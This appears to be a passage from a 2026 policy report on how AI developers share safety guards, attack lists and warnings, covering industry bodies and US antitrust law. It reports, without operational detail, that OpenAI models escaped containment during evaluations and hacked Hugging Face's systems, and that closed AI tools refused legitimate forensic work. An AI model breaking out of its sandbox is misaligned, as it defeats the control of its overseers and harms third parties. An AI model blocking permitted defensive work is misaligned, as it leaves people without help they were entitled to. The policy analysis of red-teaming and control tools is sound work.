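To choose a second guard well, a company has to know which messages each candidate misses, which overall scores don't show. It can run downloadable guards on the same prompts and count the shared misses. For private guards, competitors would have to exchange lists of successful attacks, which are dangerous if they leak. The organisers of the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues limited this risk by giving the leading developers only the attacks on their own models and on openly downloadable ones, and giving the full set only to the British and American government AI institutes.

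## Industry bodies and competition law

Developers that want to exchange tools, warnings or successful attacks need an organisation to run the exchange. Four industry bodies do some of this work or plan to. ROOST and the Open Secure AI Alliance mainly give away working software. The Frontier Model Forum passes confidential warnings between its members, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would write rules for testing. US competition law leaves room for most of this cooperation, but it is strict about rivals that agree to hold back products. A company that isn't sure what the law allows may avoid cooperation that would have been legal.

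| Body | Companies involved | What they share | Who decides | Who is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOST (2025) | Backers at launch included Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox | Open-source safety software and sample policies | A nonprofit looks after the tools, and users set their own rules | Anthropic and Meta weren't launch backers |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as of 2025 | Confidential information about threats, and research grants | Members, voluntarily | NVIDIA, xAI and the Chinese developers |
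| Open Secure AI Alliance (July 2026) | NVIDIA, Microsoft and more than 100 others | Open security tools, with an incident exchange proposed | Each contributor for its own tools, and a working group for joint guidelines | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Undecided | Meta and most open-weight developers, at first |

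### Two bodies that hand over working tools

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It first focused on moderation for online platforms. One of its tools, Osprey, came from Discord and lets platforms write rules to detect suspicious activity. Another, Coop, lets human reviewers examine flagged material. AI developers know ROOST better for its work with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard and on the policies for teenage users.

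Guards and review software complement each other, because a guard can flag thousands of messages and a small company that has downloaded one for free may have no software for reviewing them. Anyone can use ROOST's tools without joining, which makes them easier to adopt. It also means that ROOST, like the maker of any downloadable guard, can't be sure of reaching every user if it finds a fault.

The Open Secure AI Alliance is much larger. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) announced on 27 July that the foundation was joining NVIDIA and others in the new group. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches with 35 Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were conspicuously absent. Eight days later the alliance had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.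 By October its published list had 122 names, but still not those three. Meta was also missing, although it published Llama Guard. So were Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest open models.

Some of the alliance's tools are familiar kinds of guards and red-teaming software. Mistral contributed Shieldstral, a safety classifier for text and other media, with open weights and a licence that allows commercial use. Microsoft's PyRIT automates red-teaming, and its RAMPART turns past failures into tests that a developer can repeat whenever its software changes. NVIDIA's Garak checks models for data leaks and jailbreaks. A developer that adopts these tools should expect the usual transfer gaps and would have to measure them on its own product.

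Other contributions control what an agent can do, whatever the model behind it writes. NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts the files and services an agent can reach. Amazon's Cedar is a language for stating which actions are permitted. For example, a company's rule might let its agent send money only to accounts on an approved list. The rule blocks a payment to any other account whether the agent runs on Claude, GPT or Qwen, and however cleverly an attacker words the request. A component like this should transfer almost perfectly between companies that describe their payment tools in the same way. But it doesn't check the content of what an agent sends, so an agent with permission to send email can send a fraudulent one, which a guard would still have to catch.

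NVIDIA's announcement contains little evidence about performance on a competitor's systems. The best figure comes from Uber, whose open-source monitoring software handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. That figure shows the software can cope with a large company's traffic, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the software would detect elsewhere.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The alliance supports its case for open tools with a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* claims that closed AI tools then couldn't distinguish attackers from defenders and blocked essential forensic analysis. Hugging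 Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. With it, the company analysed more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion.

NVIDIA is an interested party because it leads the alliance and sells the chips that companies need to run open models themselves. In its statement, NVIDIA doesn't name the closed tools, say how many requests they refused, or say whether Hugging Face had asked any provider for less restricted access. A log of the refused requests would be much better evidence than this summary.

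The claim is still plausible. An investigator has to show a model the attacker's commands and ask what they do, and a guard can mistake this for a request for help with hacking. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers cautious about cybersecurity. If several providers' tools all refused, the investigators had the same problem as a nurse who asks about overdoses and is blocked by every assistant.

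Open models are one remedy. Another is for providers of closed models to make exceptions for people they trust, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos 5 to selected cyberdefenders with some safeguards lifted. But defenders need that approval before an emergency, and the provider could still withdraw it. An open model avoids the wait but gives attackers the same freedom. The incident therefore supports keeping a capable model under the defender's own control as a backup. It doesn't show that closed safeguards do more harm than good, and NVIDIA itself says that defenders need both open and closed models.

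### Warnings and standards

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It pays for independent safety research through a fund. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that the forum has published very few details of how the sharing works. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many warnings members have exchanged or how often a warning led to a fix.

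A warning helps in a different way from a tool. If Google tells OpenAI about a new jailbreak, OpenAI still has to try it on its own models and design a fix. Companies outside the forum don't get the warning, much like the network equipment makers that learned of Heartbleed only when the public did.

The alliance has proposed an exchange that would reach more people, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation asked for comments on it in August 2026, while an alliance working group was drafting it. The drafters include CrowdStrike, whose faulty update showed how far one mistake can spread. SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses in confidence, inform those affected, look for safeguards that keep failing, and publish recommendations that developers could use without being members.

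The fourth body grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July, Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reported that he wanted an American-led organisation that would examine the most capable models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. He based the idea on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the body's tentative name.

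Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the target for launching the authority is the end of 2026 or early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that it would specify how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. The authority does not appear to have launched by early December.

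The planned authority would start out weaker than FINRA, to which it has been compared. US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. The three AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. According to 李, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. The authority would therefore start with no supervisor and no legal power over companies that declined to join.

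The two camps have found it easier to sign general promises together. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI accepted a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Duball (2026) reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it came with no means of enforcement. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to ten principles for responsible development in December. Neither agreement includes a tool that developers can install. A common audit standard could still help components spread, because a company that has to pass the same audit as its rivals has more reason to use the same tests.

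### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on cooperation between competitors, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts apply it in two ways. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

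Good intentions aren't enough under either approach. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. AI companies that agreed to limit competition probably couldn't defend the agreement just by arguing that AI is dangerous. They would have to show, for example, that it gave customers a better product or more reliable information.

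A breach of the law also requires an agreement. A company that publishes a guard on its own initiative hasn't agreed on anything with its rivals, who can use the guard or ignore it. Most of the sharing that has worked so far, including Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Petri, began this way. The table ranks some other exchanges, following the reasoning of Felstead and of the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp. The details of a real agreement could change an exchange's rank.

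| Exchange | Likely concern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a guard, prompts or a test method | Very low | The company acts alone, and everyone can use the result |
| Testing each other's released models | Low | Each company remains free to sell what it likes |
| Warning rivals about attacks and incidents | Low | The warning needs no commercial details |
| Writing a common safety standard | Low to moderate | A fair process helps, but the standard could exclude a rival |
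| Testing each other's unreleased models | Moderate | The tester may learn a rival's launch plans |
| Agreeing to delay releases or pause development | High | The companies jointly restrict what they produce |
| Agreeing on prices or dividing up customers | Very high | Courts treat this as illegal per se |

Companies can often reduce the competition-law risk by sharing less. Suppose Company A finds a prompt that makes its unreleased model give instructions for a nerve agent. Company B needs the prompt and a way to grade the reply, but not the model's name, its launch date or which customers have asked for it. An intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum could remove those details before passing on the warning.

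Antitrust law in the United States is fairly permissive towards private standards. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, counts about 600 private organisations that write standards there, for products from building materials to medical devices. The courts were very suspicious of private safety standards in the 1960s but now judge genuine ones under the rule of reason. In the leading case, a maker of commercial refrigerators lost its challenge to a sanitation body that had refused to approve its design. The court required proof that the body had discriminated against the company, or that its conduct as a whole was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

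A standard could do much to encourage shared components. For instance, it might require every chatbot to have a guard that catches a stated share of a secret test set, and let each company choose or build its own. Hovenkamp adds that members may agree not to use a product the organisation has identified as unsafe, and that insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet a standard.

### The difficulty with agreeing to slow down

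Agreements to slow development are legally much riskier. In one scheme Felstead discusses, a company would tell its competitors when a model failed a safety threshold, and all of them would stop developing such models until they had dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction on output, a classic offence under the Sherman Act.

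OpenAI's charter contains a promise that could raise the same problem. OpenAI promises there to stop competing with another careful project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A company can stop competing on its own, but it can hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, so keeping the promise would probably involve an agreement to produce less.

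Hovenkamp is more sceptical about the purpose of such agreements. He thinks companies that could set the pace of innovation together would choose the most profitable pace, which would almost certainly be too slow for everybody else. He cites a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls, which included sharing their patents, to delay fitting the equipment. The carmakers settled, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. But the case illustrates the risk that companies will share a safety technology and still agree, in effect, that none of them will be the first to use it.

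The boundary between a legal standard and an illegal pause isn't always clear. A rule that no member will release a model that fails a certain test resembles an ordinary product standard, especially if the test is public and independent auditors run it. A rule that no member will train a larger model before next summer looks more like an illegal pause, because it applies to safe and unsafe models alike and competitors would have chosen the date together. A rule that halts all development when one company's model fails falls between the two. Shared guards and test sets would make the first kind of rule easier to write, because they would give the companies something specific to pass or fail.

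### How uncertainty deters legal cooperation

A company may turn down a project that would probably survive in court. Anyone who wins a private antitrust suit can normally recover three times their losses. Suppose joint testing would save a company $5 million, and its lawyers see a 1% chance of losing a suit over $300 million of damage. The expected cost of the suit is:

0.01 × 3 × $300 million = $9 million

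The company would refuse, even though it had a 99% chance of being safe. If the law limited damages to the actual loss, the expected cost would fall to $3 million and the project would be worth doing. The figures are invented. They leave out legal fees and bad publicity, which would make the company more cautious, and the benefit to the public, which the company has little reason to count.

Felstead suggests that this fear may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. That is possible, and the agreement they nearly signed in 2026 also covered only released models. But secrecy would explain it just as well, since neither company would want a rival to examine a product before its launch. Companies can also use antitrust law as a respectable excuse to avoid cooperation they never wanted. Clearer rules would show how much of the reluctance is due to the law.

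### Guidance, an exemption or neither

Anthropic has asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation are allowed. Felstead proposes several ways they could do this. The quickest would be for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to restore the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a section on AI safety. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, though this is more work.

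Congress could do more by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual loss. Joint work on a guard or a test set could well qualify. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow, temporary exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger. Another possible model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchanged information about cyber threats. A similar exemption would suit sharing jailbreaks.

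Others think the existing law is adequate for most purposes. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection. Hovenkamp's account of standards supports this view. No exemption for AI safety appears to have become law, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have gone ahead with planning their authority, so they evidently don't think they need one to start.

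The companies' larger request has met with hostility. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. Former FTC chair Lina Khan has also opposed any exemption for AI from existing laws.

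Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chair, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines when he was a commissioner, which gave Felstead some hope that the agency would write new ones. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. He could refuse that permission and still publish guidance on joint testing without contradicting himself.

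For these components, guidance seems a better remedy than an exemption. Nobody needs an exemption to publish a guard, and companies have already tested each other's released models without one. Clear rules would help most with sharing unreleased models and private lists of attacks, which is useful but legally uncertain. A broad exemption would mainly help companies that want to slow down together. Some people think they should, but that is a separate argument, and mixing it with the case for sharing safety components has made ordinary safety cooperation look more suspicious than it is. American guidance would not protect companies from competition authorities elsewhere, so companies sharing worldwide would still need legal advice in several countries.

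### Rules that suit the companies that write them

Smaller developers have reason to worry about any body that their largest competitors run. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the Standards Authority could become a barrier to entry and leave developers of open models with little say in its rules. Compliance costs are part of the problem. A $3 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company earning $30 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one earning $15 million.

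The content of a rule can matter even more than its cost. Suppose a standard required developers to be able to switch off a model within an hour of finding a serious flaw. OpenAI could do this for a model that runs only on computers it controls, but a developer that had published its model's weights couldn't, because thousands of people would already have copies. The rule's supporters might sincerely want to reduce the risk of biological weapons, or they might want to exclude a cheaper competitor, and readers couldn't tell which from the wording alone.

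Hovenkamp describes a case in which the makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring abused a standards body in this way. The National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on approving plastic pipes, which threatened the steel companies' sales. The companies recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against approval, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The association later reversed its decision under the threat of antitrust action, and plastic pipes are now common.

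One reply to the objection is that the authority wouldn't assess Meta or most open-weight developers at first, though it could later if their models became capable enough. This spares them the immediate burden but doesn't give them a vote, and the founders would have chosen the tests and thresholds by the time these developers were assessed. Giving open-weight developers a seat from the beginning would answer the objection more convincingly.

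Courts can punish abuse, as they did in the plastic pipe case, but the vote took place in 1980 and the Supreme Court didn't rule until 1988. A young AI company could easily fail while it waited for a judgment. The possibility of a lawsuit should still make the founders of a standards body more careful. That is a good reason not to give the body a broad antitrust exemption, which would also take away an excluded competitor's main protection.

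Commentators disagree about who should supervise such a body. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator under White House control, and notes that the companies already have internal safety systems. Steele (2026), in an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, argues from the example of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow part but can't replace public oversight. Independent auditors would make it harder for the founders to distort test results, but the founders could still choose tests that suit their own products, so Steele has the stronger case on writing the rules.

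Government involvement doesn't guarantee openness, and a company can't prepare for a test it isn't allowed to see. In August 2026, leading AI companies met at the White House to discuss a voluntary framework for the most capable models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy that the government hadn't published the framework.

The alliance has its own commercial interests. It asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets and warns against blanket restrictions on them, a policy that would suit NVIDIA and many of the other members. A standard written by the alliance might be too lenient about the risks of published weights, while one written by the Standards Authority might be too strict. Involving both groups in writing the standard would help make it fair.

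Free components could remove part of the barrier. If a standard required every product to have a guard and an incident log, a start-up could meet much of it with tools from ROOST or the alliance and pay mainly for testing them on its own model. The authority could commit to requiring a safeguard only when there is a free version that a small developer can run, or to paying for one where there isn't.
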